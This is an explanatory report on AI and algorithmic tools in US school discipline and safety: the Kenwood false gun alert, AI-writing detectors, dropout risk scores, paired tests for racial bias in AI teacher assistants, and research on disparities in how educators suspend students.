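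### The false weapon alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of October 20, 2025, police officers pointed guns at Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, while he was waiting with friends for a ride home after football practice. He had been eating Doritos a few minutes earlier and told The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation, that he had put the empty bag in his pocket.

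The county's schools use Omnilert, which searches video from thousands of existing security cameras for objects that resemble firearms. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, explains that company staff review images of possible weapons before passing them to the district. They reviewed the image of Allen and passed it on. A later lawsuit alleges that the software estimated the probability of a gun at 90 per cent.

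Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, three people had reviewed and cancelled it: the district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager, and a Maryland Safe Schools facilitator with the county police. Under the district's procedure, a cancelled alert requires no further action.

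The principal didn't know that the alert had been cancelled. She received alerts only "for awareness purposes" and had no role in deciding whether they were valid. According to The Banner's account of an investigation by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, she opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the text message announcing a cancellation.

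At 7:17, eleven minutes after safety staff had resolved the alert, the principal reported it to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. That officer called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first police arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The students' complaint says that officers ordered four teenagers onto their knees at gunpoint, then handcuffed and searched them. The principal told investigators that she noticed the alert had been cancelled only after she had tried to reach safety staff and heard from the police that they had cleared the grounds.

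The four students sued on November 17, 2026. Eberhart (2026), in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held...*, lists Omnilert, the school system, the county and several officials among the defendants. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says the principal overrode the cancellation, which would mean she reversed a correct decision without the authority to do so. The inspector general found that she hadn't seen the cancellation. That finding rests partly on the principal's own account, and no court has ruled on it, but it fits with her attempt to reach safety staff.

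Other people could also have stopped the response. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department, and Omnilert says the system notified all of them of the cancellation. Engel asks why none of the ten told the officers who were on their way. His clients also claim in their suit that those officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. The inspector general also found, according to WMAR-2 News, that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

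In the Kenwood case, three people reviewed the alert and reached the right conclusion within about two minutes. This human review did not protect Allen because a fourth person knew about the alert but not the reviewers' conclusion. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts.

Dmitry Sokolowski, the founder of Omnilert's rival VOLT AI, says in The Banner's *AI-powered weapons detection system coming to county schools* that he doesn't believe such an incident would happen with his product, because a person decides that a threat is real before the alert goes to the school or to emergency dispatchers. Keeping unconfirmed alerts away from principals might have helped, but Omnilert's staff had also looked at the image before anyone at the district did, and they passed it on.

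Whether the software failed depends on what it was expected to do. The superintendent said that it "did what it was supposed to do", according to Government Technology, and Omnilert called the alert a false positive from a system that had responded as designed. After the students sued, the company told WMAR-2 News that it was sorry for their fear. It said it sends anything that could be a firearm for human review because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome, and added that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". This is a reasonable way to set up a detector, but it means deliberately accepting many false alarms, so students' safety depends on what happens after each one.

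The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects the software first flagged, and that fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts the district then received required a call to the police. Together, these figures suggest that the police were needed for fewer than four in every 10,000 objects flagged. The lawsuit claims from the second figure that more than 99 per cent of alerts were false. Matthews points out that this goes too far, since some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

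The software can also miss a gun. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system was running but didn't identify the handgun before the shooting started. The student may not be able to prove this, but the case shows why the company would rather send too many alerts than too few. Schools feel the same pressure. In February 2026, Montgomery County, another Maryland district, told families about a trial of VOLT AI, and the next day a sixteen-year-old shot a classmate at one of its high schools. The Baltimore County councilman who called for a review after Kenwood said that the school system and police had shown him cases in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes, but the public statement doesn't describe any.

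Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software looks for objects and doesn't consider a person's race or gender. Software built that way could still make mistakes more often with some groups of students, and it would take a test to find out whether it does. Davis also wonders whether the principal would have called anyone about white students, which can't be determined by inspecting the software.

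The school didn't punish Allen, since the supposed gun was a bag of chips. But Engel says that one of the officers thanked the boys for not running, because running "would have been a real problem". A frightened teenager who ran from armed officers could have faced serious consequences for running, or been shot.

### AI-writing detectors

An AI-writing detector estimates whether a chatbot wrote a piece of text. Students usually encounter it through their classroom teacher, who may run the software, judge the result and make the accusation without telling the school office. In the survey by Laird and colleagues, 43 per cent of teachers said they use these tools regularly, and another 27 per cent had tried them.

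In Prince George's County, Maryland, a teacher ran a student's work through an AI detector and accused her of using AI. The district said the teacher had used the tool independently, that the district doesn't pay for it, and that staff training advises against relying on such tools because of their documented inaccuracies. After a meeting about the accusation, the teacher reportedly no longer believed the student had used AI.

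Teacher judgement corrected the error here, but only after the accusation, and because somebody arranged a meeting. A quieter student might have accepted the zero. The district's advice evidently hadn't stopped the teacher from using the detector. A district that hasn't bought a tool may not know who is using it.

At least 12 per cent of the teachers Laird and colleagues surveyed knew of a student at their school who had been accused of cheating with AI when the accusation couldn't be proved or later turned out to be false. At least as many knew of a student who had received a detention or suspension after a proven case. Laird and colleagues don't report how many of the accusations began with a detector, and they found no significant increase in these outcomes.

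The best-known evidence on detectors' errors dates from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on essays by people learning English and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly attributed more than half of the learners' essays to AI, on average, but hardly any of the eighth-graders'. Detectors and chatbots have changed a great deal since then, so those figures are not a reliable estimate of how often a detector is wrong today. They are a good reason for a school to ask a vendor for recent results on writing by students like its own, including those still learning English.

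Using AI on an essay is much more common than planning an attack, so a larger share of AI-detector alerts than of threat alerts may be true. But false alerts add up because students hand in a lot of work. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest essays and its errors are independent, a student who submits 60 pieces of writing in a year without using AI has about a 45 per cent chance of being flagged at least once. If the errors instead fall mainly on a particular writing style, most honest students will never be flagged, but a few will be accused repeatedly, and their teachers may take the repeated flags as confirmation that these students used AI.

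Staff can disprove a false weapon alert by checking the student's pocket. No equally simple check can clear a student accused of using AI, because the essay looks the same either way. The teacher needs other evidence, perhaps from earlier drafts or from asking the student to explain what she wrote. A school psychology professor who surveyed 303 educators and other school professionals in Wisconsin argues in Fortune (2026) that schools should ask whether there is evidence that students learned anything, as well as whether they are using AI to cheat. A teacher can't answer either question from a detector's percentage, but talking with the student about the essay would help with both.

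### Risk scores built from school records

A risk score is a prediction of what a student will do, rather than a report of something the student has done. It is usually calculated from attendance, grades and past discipline. In a survey by Laird and colleagues, 61 per cent of teachers said their school uses data to predict things like which students may drop out or aren't ready for college. One in five said their school or district predicts which students are more likely to commit a crime or an act of violence. Over two-thirds of parents were concerned about this use.

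Wisconsin's education department developed its Dropout Early Warning System in the early 2010s to identify students, mostly in middle school, who were unlikely to graduate on time, so that schools could help them. The system used attendance, test scores, disciplinary records and changes of school, as well as race and family income. In 2023, the news site The Markup reported that nearly three-quarters of the system's predictions that a student wouldn't graduate on time were wrong. These false alarms were considerably more common for Black and Hispanic students than for white students.

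Juan Perdomo and colleagues evaluated the system the same year in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, using nearly a decade of data. They found that it accurately sorted students by their risk of dropping out. This is compatible with The Markup's figure because most students graduate, so even a group at unusually high risk can consist mainly of future graduates. The system may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the researchers couldn't rule out that it had no effect. They also argued that the state could direct help just as efficiently using students' schools and districts, without scoring individual children.

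The Wisconsin score was meant to get students help, and a false alarm that gets a student a tutor does little harm. But staff may remember the label when the student gets into trouble. Suppose Owen's school has a similar system. His score goes up because he was late four times after taking his sister to school, and because he has an October entry for swearing when he dropped his lunch tray. The assistant principal sees "high risk" next to his name on the morning she reads his message about burning the school down. She might treat the score and the alert as two independent reasons to worry, but neither the lateness nor the swearing is evidence that he would start a fire.

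## Testing recommendations for unequal treatment

Wisconsin's false alarms were more common for Black and Hispanic students, but those students may also have had different attendance and test scores from white students. The totals can't show how the system would have treated two students of different races with the same record. A school checking whether software treats Owen differently because of his race has the same problem, because its real cases differ in many ways besides race.

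In a paired test, the tester gives the software invented cases that are identical except for one trait, such as the student's name or race. A consistent difference in the output must then come from that trait, or from something the software associates with it.

### How to run a paired test

To test an assistant that recommends responses to misconduct, Owen's district could start by writing referrals that resemble its own. Owen's referral, about the phone and the swearing, could serve as one. The set should mix subjective offences, such as defiance, with clearer ones, such as bringing drugs to school, because software may treat students alike for one kind and not for the other. It should also include cases that could reasonably go either way. If the assistant recommends suspension for everyone who brings a knife, the knife referral can't reveal a difference in who gets suspended.

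The tester then changes only the student's identity. A referral can state the student's race, or it can use a name that people tend to associate with Black or white families. Names are closer to what a hurried teacher types, but they carry other associations too. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which models also took names as clues to income. A difference in recommendations between two names may therefore reflect assumptions about income as well as race. Using a dozen names for each group at least keeps the result from depending on one unusual name.

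A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the tester runs every version many times, starting a new conversation for each run. It is best to test the product the school would buy and record the date, because vendors add their own instructions to the underlying model and change them over time. Testing different kinds of incidents matters as much as repeating each test, because two hundred runs of Owen's referral, which involves a phone and swearing, would not show how the product handles fights.

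The district decides what to count before anyone reads the plans, because a scorer who chooses afterwards can find some difference between any two sets. The district might count whether a plan mentions removing the student from class, whether it mentions praise or rewards, and whether it tells staff to hear the student's side. Someone then deletes the names and pronouns, shuffles the plans and gives them to scorers who don't know which group each plan came from. A scorer who expects bias and can see the names may read the same word as harsh in one student's plan and attentive in another's.

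The last step is to compare the two groups' plans. As a simple check, the tester can also split one group's plans into two random halves and compare those. If two halves of the white students' plans differ from each other as much as the white students' plans differ from the Black students', the tester hasn't found evidence of unequal treatment.

Minga's counting rules should pass any paired test, since they use a student's count and ignore his name. They would pass even in a school where staff scan some late students and let others in without scanning them, because a paired test examines what software does with a referral and can't show whether the referral was fair.

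### The test of MagicSchool and Gemini

In August 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, published a widely reported paired test as part of its assessment of AI assistants for teachers. It rated the category "Moderate Risk" overall (Common Sense Media, 2025). Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* describes how the test worked.

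The researchers used two tools that draft behaviour plans: one from MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers, and a Google Classroom shortcut that had Gemini "Generate behavior intervention strategies". They wrote one prompt about a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively, and ran it 50 times with white-coded names and 50 times with Black-coded names. Half of the names in each group were girls' names.

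Common Sense Media concluded that the plans were more punitive for students with Black-coded names and more supportive for students with white-coded names. Robbie Torney, who directs its AI programmes, described the pattern slightly differently to Coffey (2025) in *More Schools Are Considering Education-Focused AI Tools*. He said that girls with white-coded names received more supportive responses, while students with Black-coded names received shorter and less helpful ones.

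Chalkbeat quotes parts of three of Gemini's plans:

| Name in the prompt | Response to aggression | Positive reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Annie | "consistent non-escalating responses" | "consistent positive reinforcement" |
| Lakeesha | "immediate" responses | For "desired behaviors" |
| Kareem | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Kareem's plan only advised staff to define expectations clearly and teach replacement behaviours.

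These extracts don't look very punitive. An "immediate" response to aggression could mean punishing Lakeesha on the spot, or stepping in before anyone gets hurt. Positive reinforcement is always for desired behaviour, so her plan and Annie's barely differ on that point. Kareem's plan is the most worrying of the three because it offers his teacher so little. But he is the only boy, so without a plan for a white-coded boy, a reader can't tell whether race or sex made the difference. The full set of plans may well contain stronger evidence.

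MagicSchool and Google both said they couldn't reproduce the findings. Google still turned off the shortcut as a precaution while it looked into the concerns, according to *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025). That was a reasonable response, but a limited one, because teachers who can open Gemini can presumably type the same request themselves. MagicSchool's website advertised "an unbiased tool to aid in decision-making for restorative practices". The company replied that it warns users about bias and tells them not to enter students' names, and that it was working with Common Sense Media to improve how it detects bias.

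An outsider can't tell who is right. Common Sense Media's public page for the assessment, *AI Teacher Assistants*, contains no prompts, outputs or scoring rules for the name test. The companies' replies, as Chalkbeat and Prothero report them, don't include the number of plans they generated or the names they used.

Publishing the prompt and the list of names would let the companies run the same test rather than a similar one. With all the outputs, independent scorers could count the punitive plans without knowing which student each was for. They could also check whether one product or a couple of names produced most of the gap, and whether each tool wrote 100 plans or the two wrote 100 in total, which Chalkbeat's description leaves unclear. The scoring rules would show whether a word like "immediate" counted as punitive. If the companies reported no gap and published the same details, readers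 could judge whether they had run enough plans to detect one.

None of this would show how the products behave today. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Gemini K–12, Google's version for schools, "High" risk in January 2026, but its main concerns were inappropriate content, mental health and poor boundaries, so the rating doesn't confirm the earlier finding about names. The organization's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* says that some of its funding comes from makers of the technologies it evaluates, but that it keeps full editorial independence. Any influence from that money would probably soften its criticism of the companies.

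### How many plans a test needs

Some arithmetic shows how two honest testers could disagree. Suppose an assistant uses punitive wording in 30 per cent of the plans it writes for one group and 45 per cent of those it writes for another. To judge whether a gap like this could be chance, a tester can calculate z, which is the gap divided by the amount that such gaps typically vary by chance. With *n* plans in each group:

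z = (0.45 − 0.30) ÷ √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ *n* + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ *n*)

Researchers commonly treat a z above 1.96 as statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about 5 per cent of tests.

| Plans per group | z | Tests in which chance alone would give a gap this large | Tests that would detect a real gap of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.1 | 27% | 20% |
| 50 | 1.6 | 12% | 35% |
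| 100 | 2.2 | 3% | 60% |
| 200 | 3.1 | 0.2% | 88% |

With 50 plans per group, a test would miss a real gap of 15 percentage points about two times out of three. If Google or MagicSchool ran a test of that size and found no gap, that would be weak evidence that their tools treat students equally. Common Sense Media's test also had 50 plans per group, so it could reliably detect only gaps larger than 15 points. A comparison of the girls alone would have only 25 plans per group, unless each tool wrote a separate set of 100 plans.

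Even 200 plans per group can mislead if they all come from one referral and two names. The formula treats each plan as separate evidence, but these plans are good evidence only about that referral and those names.

A teacher who reads one plan cannot see the gap. In this example, 30 per cent of the plans for the better-treated group also contain punitive wording, and most of the plans for the other group contain none. Torney was looking for bias, but he told Prothero that he thought the plans for Black-coded names were "pretty good" when he read them one at a time. He noticed the differences only when he compared the whole samples.

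A conscientious teacher might check for unequal treatment by changing the student's name and running the prompt again. At the rates above, her two plans would match on punitive wording about half the time, show the true pattern about a third of the time, and show the opposite pattern about one time in six. She would therefore learn almost nothing from the test and might be falsely reassured.

Reviewers can't solve the problem of unequal treatment by reading each plan more carefully, so the check has to be done by someone who can generate or collect hundreds of plans, such as the vendor, a district office or an outside tester.

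### ChatGPT 3.5 and ten referrals

*Leveraging ChatGPT in K-12 School Discipline* was the Duquesne University study in which four educators rated ChatGPT's advice on ten invented referrals. It was also a paired test, because each referral had five versions, describing the student as white, Black, Hispanic, Asian American or Native American. The educators rated the advice highly, but that doesn't rule out unequal treatment, since the advice could be sensible in all five versions and still differ by race.

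When the referral involved dangerous or possibly criminal conduct, the advice was consistent. A student whose locker might contain drugs got the same recommendations whatever her race. The differences appeared mostly in referrals for subjective offences:

| Referral | What differed |
|---|---|
| Frequent defiance | All the minority students got advice about cultural sensitivity. Only the white student got a suggestion of further support or outside referral. |
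| Frequent disrespect | Only the white and Black students got an instruction to enforce consequences. Everyone except the white student got the option of restorative measures before suspension. |
| Swearing in class | Only the Native American student got advice to consider his culture first. Only his version lacked advice to train teachers in managing classrooms. |
| Fight in the cafeteria | The first option was "suspension" for the white student and "immediate suspension" for the others. |

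Some of these differences favoured minority students. A principal who followed the advice on disrespect would try to repair the harm before suspending a Hispanic student but might not do so for a white one. The advice on culture is harder to classify. It might stop a principal from misreading a student, or lead the principal to explain the student's behaviour by his heritage when he was simply angry. The study raises a similar worry, that software may treat students of colour as needing cultural adjustment while offering white students individual support.

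The evidence for any of these patterns is weak. The paper doesn't report how many times each version was run or include a statistical test of the differences. Ten referrals, five labels and several recommendations in each response allow hundreds of comparisons, and some would show differences by chance. The word "immediate" might have disappeared from a second run of the Black student's referral, or appeared in a second run of the white student's. The responses were also collected over three months, during which OpenAI could have changed the model.

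The contrast between drugs and disrespect is the most interesting result because it resembles the human pattern, in which racial disparities are largest for subjective offences. But it could also reflect random variation. Schools have a standard procedure for a locker suspected of containing drugs, so ChatGPT had little room to vary its answer. "Frequently disrespectful" could describe many kinds of behaviour, so the advice might vary just as much between two runs about the same white student. Running one version twenty times would have shown how much of the variation was unrelated to race.

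The raters judged how well each response fitted good practice, not whether the five versions were equally harsh, so their agreement doesn't show whether treatment was equal. Since ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, the study is now more useful for its method than its results. The paper prints its ten referrals in full, so a district could run them properly on whatever product it is considering.

### Audits of newer models

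*Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (Castleman and Korolova, 2025) tests models for adultification bias, a prejudice researchers have documented in people, which means treating Black children as older than they are. Adults who do this to Black girls also tend to see them as more defiant and more to blame than white girls.

In one test, Castleman and Korolova asked a model to invent profiles for two students, such as Erin and Latasha, giving each girl's age, behaviour, attitude, grades and personal problems. They told the model that both girls were acting out and asked it to assign consequences, with suspension and detention as the options. They used 240 prompts, varying the names and the order of the consequences. They subtracted the share of girls with white-coded names who got suspension from the share of girls with Black-coded names who did.

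| Model | Gap in suspensions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 percentage points |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 14 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 9 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 points (not statistically significant) |

If GPT-4o suspended exactly one girl in each pair, a gap of 16 points means that it suspended the Black-coded girl in 58 per cent of pairs and the white-coded girl in 42 per cent. It showed no gap between Asian and white girls, which suggests that it wasn't harsher on every minority.

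GPT-3.5, the oldest of these models, had the smallest gap, and within each family the larger model was more biased. A vendor's claim to have upgraded to a better model is therefore no reason to skip the test.

Castleman and Korolova also asked the models directly to rate girls of different races on traits such as defiance and danger to others. GPT-4o rated Black girls lower than white girls on these traits, yet chose suspension for them more often when it had to assign a consequence. A school that tested an assistant by asking it about race could be badly misled.

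This study bears on discipline less directly than the word "suspension" suggests, because the model made up what each girl had done, and the two cases differed. In one example from Llama 70B, Erin disrupts class and talks back to teachers, while Latasha gets into a fight that damages property. Given those facts, it is reasonable to suspend Latasha and not Erin. The unfairness is in the details the model invented, and in a real school the teacher supplies those details. The finding matters most for software that adds details of its own, such as an assistant that turns a two-line note into a full narrative or a behaviour plan.

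The prompt also presented two girls and two consequences. This can reveal a slight preference that would never change the advice about one student. The closest real case is probably an administrator asking how to punish two students who fought each other.

Adamczyk and colleagues tested newer models on a much larger scale. They wrote 900 short descriptions of students and made 15 versions of each. One version said only "a student", and the others added a label for race and sex, social class or immigrant background. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini Flash 3.5, answered multiple-choice questions about each student in the role of an experienced school counsellor, producing 243,000 answers. The models could reply only with a letter from A to D, so nobody had to judge whether a phrase sounded harsh.

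The most consistent differences were by class. When given almost no other information, models rated low-income students' prospects after graduation 0.59 points below those of an unlabelled student on a four-point scale, and affluent students' prospects 0.39 points above. Race had a less consistent effect. Asian students often did better than the unlabelled student, and Black girls did better in college counselling, which is the opposite of what researchers have found in teachers.

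Labels shifted the ratings by 0.19 points on average when descriptions were vague, and by 0.07 when descriptions included concrete figures such as grades and attendance. This suggests that models rely more on a label when they have little other information. DeepSeek Reasoner remained biased even when given average figures. GPT-5.2 was the least biased overall, with no significant difference for 13 of the 14 labels.

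One of the ten situations in the study was a discipline referral. The models had to choose how severe the response should be, how far to trust the student's explanation, and whether the behaviour came from a lack of effort or from outside circumstances. The paper doesn't report how severity differed between groups, but its data and code are public, so a researcher could work this out without running anything new. The severity scale stops at a formal warning, so even a full analysis wouldn't cover suspension.

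The question about effort is the closest to Owen's case. Adamczyk and colleagues combined the answers from four situations, including discipline and attendance. When the description was vague but positive, the models' answers attributed problems to a lack of effort more for immigrant and working-class students than for an unlabelled student. When the description gave average figures, the answers did so less for these students than for the unlabelled one. An administrator who asks why Owen keeps arriving late could therefore get a harsher or kinder explanation depending on how much detail she includes.

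A specific account of the incident, including what the student said and did, is probably safer to give an assistant than a longer record. The figures in this study included the number of past disciplinary incidents. Adding that number might make the software rely less on a label, but it could also bring in any bias in whom staff reported.

### Why removing names helps only in part

MagicSchool tells users to leave out students' names, and the staff at Holmen Middle School already do so. This is good advice, because a name doesn't help explain why a student swore, and a name that is left out can't affect the software's recommendation. Although MagicSchool could fairly object that Common Sense Media tested its tool in a way the company tells teachers to avoid, a test should cover what teachers actually do, and some will type a name at the end of a long day.

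A referral can reveal a student's background through details other than his name, such as that he is learning English, gets free lunches or lives with his grandmother. Class had the most consistent effect in Adamczyk and colleagues' study, so a remark about free lunches could change the recommendation even if nothing in the referral points to race. A tester can check this by leaving the name out and varying one such detail at a time.

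Some of these details should change the advice, such as the news about Owen's mother, so before testing, a district has to decide which facts ought to matter. Whether a student receives free lunches shouldn't affect how severely a school punishes swearing, but a family emergency might. An assistant that gave every student the same plan would pass every paired test, but it would be useless because it would ignore the facts that should matter.

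Removing the student's name doesn't change the teacher's description, and a teacher may be quicker to call a Black student threatening than a white student who did the same thing. An ordinary paired test can't detect this because it deliberately keeps the description the same. The district could run a second test that keeps the student the same and varies the wording, so that he swears at the teacher in one version and becomes threatening in the other. If the recommended consequence changes from a detention to a suspension, an administrator would know to ask what the student actually said.

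Leaving a student's name out of the notes also doesn't help much when the software is connected to student records. In Resolve, an overly harsh decision from October would still count against the student.

Names are also useful for checking the software later, because a district can't compare plans for different groups of students without knowing whom each plan was for. The district can instead label each plan with a random number and keep the list that matches numbers to students where the assistant can't reach it.

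## What educators' judgement adds and where it errs

A paired test keeps the facts of an incident fixed, but in a real case an educator can look for more, and sometimes a new fact changes what the school should do.

Suppose a lunch supervisor sees a student, Maya, turn round in the queue and shove another student, Jordan, into a table. The supervisor reports it as physical aggression. It is Maya's second such entry this year, so the discipline matrix sets a day's suspension. The assistant principal asks Maya what happened just before the shove, and she says Jordan pulled out her hearing aid. A student who isn't friends with either of them saw him do it and says it wasn't the first time.

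Maya still shoved someone, and the school might reasonably give her a lunch detention. But suspending her would teach Jordan that he can get her sent home by pulling out her hearing aid, and would teach Maya not to bother telling anyone. The school now mainly has to deal with Jordan. Software would have had the supervisor's description and a count of two, both accurate.

Even without software, adults make the mistake of punishing students who were provoked. Center for Health Journalism's *Sacramento Schools' Black Student Suspension Rates Remain High Despite Promises* quotes a former student who recalls that if a bully pushed him in class and he pushed back a little, he was the one who got punished.

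### What a reviewer can find out

Software that compares statements, as Resolve does, could flag that Maya and Jordan disagree. Half the adults in the building may know that Jordan's best friend gave the third statement and that the supervisor has disliked Maya since September, but the software probably wouldn't have that information.

A school's records may well list a student's disability, but they can't show whether it played a part in a particular shove. Events at home may not be recorded at all. Advocates quoted in Stocktonia's *California school suspension rates remain high despite reforms* (2025) give the example of a student who acts out after moving to a new foster placement and hasn't yet told anyone about the move. Someone has to ask, and the student has to trust that person enough to answer. Owen, for example, might tell his homeroom teacher about the hospital but not the assistant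 principal.

A reviewer may also be able to predict how a consequence will affect a particular student. For most students, an after-school detention is a nuisance, but for Owen it means nobody collects his sister. A boy who hates school may see a suspension as a day off.

Knowing something about a student's home can also mislead educators. In an experiment reported in *Preschool Expulsion Risk Factors*, teachers read about a preschooler's behaviour and rated the child. They then read about the child's parents, who were cooperative in some versions and uncooperative in others, and rated the child again. The second ratings varied with how cooperative the parents were, although the child had done nothing new. Suppose Owen's mother hasn't answered the school's messages about his lateness because she is in hospital. An administrator who knows only that she hasn't answered may think worse of Owen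 than one who knows nothing about her.

### Whom American schools suspend

Educators have made most disciplinary decisions without software, and the federal government collects data on them. The latest figures, published on August 31, 2026, cover more than 97,000 public schools in the 2023–24 school year. According to WLRN's *5 things civil rights data says about public schools* (2026), schools gave 2.5 million students, about one in twenty, at least one out-of-school suspension. They gave 2.3 million students an in-school suspension. Both numbers rose by about 100,000 in two years.

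Dan Losen of the National Center for Youth Law, who has analysed these data for more than 25 years, told NPR that students missed over 14 million days of school through suspension. That is about 28 days for every 100 students. Black students lost over four times as many days as white students, presumably after adjusting for the sizes of the two groups.

Students with disabilities made up 19 per cent of enrolment, and schools suspended them at disproportionately high rates. Two years earlier, according to Disability Scoop's *Ed Department Report Reveals Sharp Inequities For Students With IEPs, 504 Plans* (2025), they were 17 per cent of students and 29 per cent of those given an out-of-school suspension. They were therefore about twice as likely as other students to receive one.

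Schools report these figures themselves, and past collections have contained errors. Sawchuk and Stone (2026), in *Ed. Dept. Releases Data on Schools' Racial Disparities Months Late*, say that Education Week wouldn't print any of the new numbers until it had checked them. The figures may change somewhat, but data-entry mistakes are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

Students with unsettled homes lose a lot of school too. In California, Stocktonia reports, white foster children lost 74 days per 100 students and Black foster children lost 122. These numbers would probably be lower if administrators routinely found out about new placements and made allowances for them. Foster children may also misbehave more because of what has happened to them.

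These totals don't establish bias. The same totals could result if some groups misbehaved more, if schools with many Black students were stricter with everyone, or if adults punished Black students more harshly for the same conduct. Researchers have tried several ways to tell these explanations apart.

### Teachers' reactions to a second offence

In *Two strikes*, Okonofua and Eberhardt (2015) ran what amounts to a paired test on teachers. Working primary and secondary teachers read school records of two minor incidents, one of classroom disruption and one of insubordination. The records differed only in the student's name, which was either one like Greg or one like Darnell (Society for Personality and Social Psychology). After each incident, the teachers rated how severe it was, how much it would irritate them and how severely they would discipline the student (Stanford News, 2015).

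The gap opened after the second incident. Pacific Standard's *Going to the Principal's Office, in Black or White* reports that teachers were then around 25 per cent more troubled by Darnell's behaviour than by Greg's, and thought Darnell deserved about 30 per cent more severe punishment. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Discipline Gap* reports that Greg's second incident troubled them no more than his first. These percentages compare ratings on a scale, where a move from 4 to 5 is a rise of 25 per cent, so they can't be converted into days of suspension.

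The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Stanford Study Examines the Reasons Behind Racial Disparities in School Discipline* (2015) reports that the teachers were also more likely to see Darnell's two incidents as part of a pattern and to imagine themselves suspending him in future. This matters for any software that shows a reviewer the student's record. Owen has two entries for swearing, and an administrator has to judge whether they are a pattern or two bad days. The experiments suggest that her answer may depend partly on the student's name.

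Only the name varied, so it must have caused the difference, although it may have suggested income as well as race. The experiments can't show how much of the national gap comes from this effect. The teachers were judging a child they had never met and had no power to suspend. A teacher who has known a student for a year may rely less on a stereotype, or may have built up resentment that reinforces it.

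Later work supports the finding, but not very independently. In *When policy and psychology meet*, Okonofua, Perez and Darling-Hammond (2020) used the same set-up in preregistered studies of 246 and then 243 teachers, mainly to test remedies. A combination of three policy and psychological measures reduced the racial inequality in teachers' decisions, which implies that the inequality existed. But Okonofua led both projects, and the students were again fictional. The systematic review *Interventions to Address Racism in Disciplinary Actions in K-12 Schools* calls the evidence promising and suggests repeating the study in real classrooms.

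### Students punished for the same fight

School records describe real disciplinary decisions, but they don't establish whether two students did the same thing. Researchers can address this by comparing students who took part in the same incident.

In July 2026, Youngsun Lee, Jing Liu and Emily Penner compared students involved in the same incident, using two years of records from a southern district of 70,000 students. According to FutureEd's *Suspension Alternatives Don't Close Racial Discipline Gaps*, Black students were 2.5 percentage points more likely than white students in the same fight to receive an out-of-school suspension, and nearly three times as likely to have a school resource officer involved. White students were more likely to lose privileges as their most severe consequence. Shi and Zhu's *Equal Time for Equal Crime?* also compared students within the same incident, using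 statewide records, and concluded that there was bias.

Two students in the same fight may have done different things, as Maya and Jordan did. If the Black students in these fights more often threw the first punch or had longer records, part of the gap could be fair. But a longer record could reflect earlier unfair discipline. The comparison also leaves out fights that an adult broke up and never reported.

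For other offences, such as disruption, Lee and colleagues found little difference between Black and white students whom teachers had referred for the same violation. FutureEd takes this to suggest that disparities arise less in everyday rule enforcement than in administrators' decisions about serious incidents. But the comparison includes only students who had already been referred, so it can't detect unfairness in teachers' decisions to refer them.

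The district's totals suggest that much of the racial gap in suspensions arises at referral, before an administrator opens a file. Black students made up 42 per cent of enrolment, 62 per cent of referrals and 74 per cent of suspensions. Per student, they received referrals at about 2.3 times the rate of everyone else, and their referrals led to suspension about 1.7 times as often.

### Differences in behaviour and between schools

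Researchers disagree about whether behaviour explains the gap in suspensions between Black and white students. John Paul Wright and colleagues used a national survey that followed children from kindergarten, and argued in 2014 that the gap disappeared once they accounted for earlier problem behaviour. Francis Huang reanalysed the same survey in 2020 and found that the gap remained. The disagreement is hard to settle with such data, because adults' ratings of children's behaviour may contain the same bias as their decisions about punishment.

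Differences between schools can also produce a racial gap in suspensions. For example, one school might be 80 per cent Black and suspend 10 per cent of its students, while another of equal size is 20 per cent Black and suspends 4 per cent. Together they suspend 8.8 per cent of their Black students and 5.2 per cent of the rest, even though each school suspends both groups at the same rate. Barrett, McEachin and colleagues (2017), in *Disparities in Student Discipline by Race and Family Income*, therefore split the gap into differences between districts, between schools in the same district and within schools.

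In California, suspension rates seem to differ both between schools and between racial groups within them. *Beyond the Ban*, from the UCLA Center for the Transformation of Schools, found that rates for all groups were mostly higher in predominantly Black schools. In predominantly white schools, rates were lower for almost every group but still disproportionately high for Black students.

An administrator can't discover that her school is unusually strict by reviewing its cases more carefully, because she has nothing to compare them with.

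### The teachers who write most of the referrals

Teachers differ widely in how often they send students to the office. *Troublemakers?* (Liu, Penner and Gao, 2023) examined this in a California district. According to the University of Maryland's *Discouraging Math*, five per cent of the teachers wrote nearly 35 per cent of the referrals, or about one every four days each, while the others averaged fewer than one every two months. Brookings' *Disciplinary referrals, teachers, and the sources of racial disciplinary disproportionalities* adds that about half of the teachers who referred anyone wrote five or fewer referrals a year.

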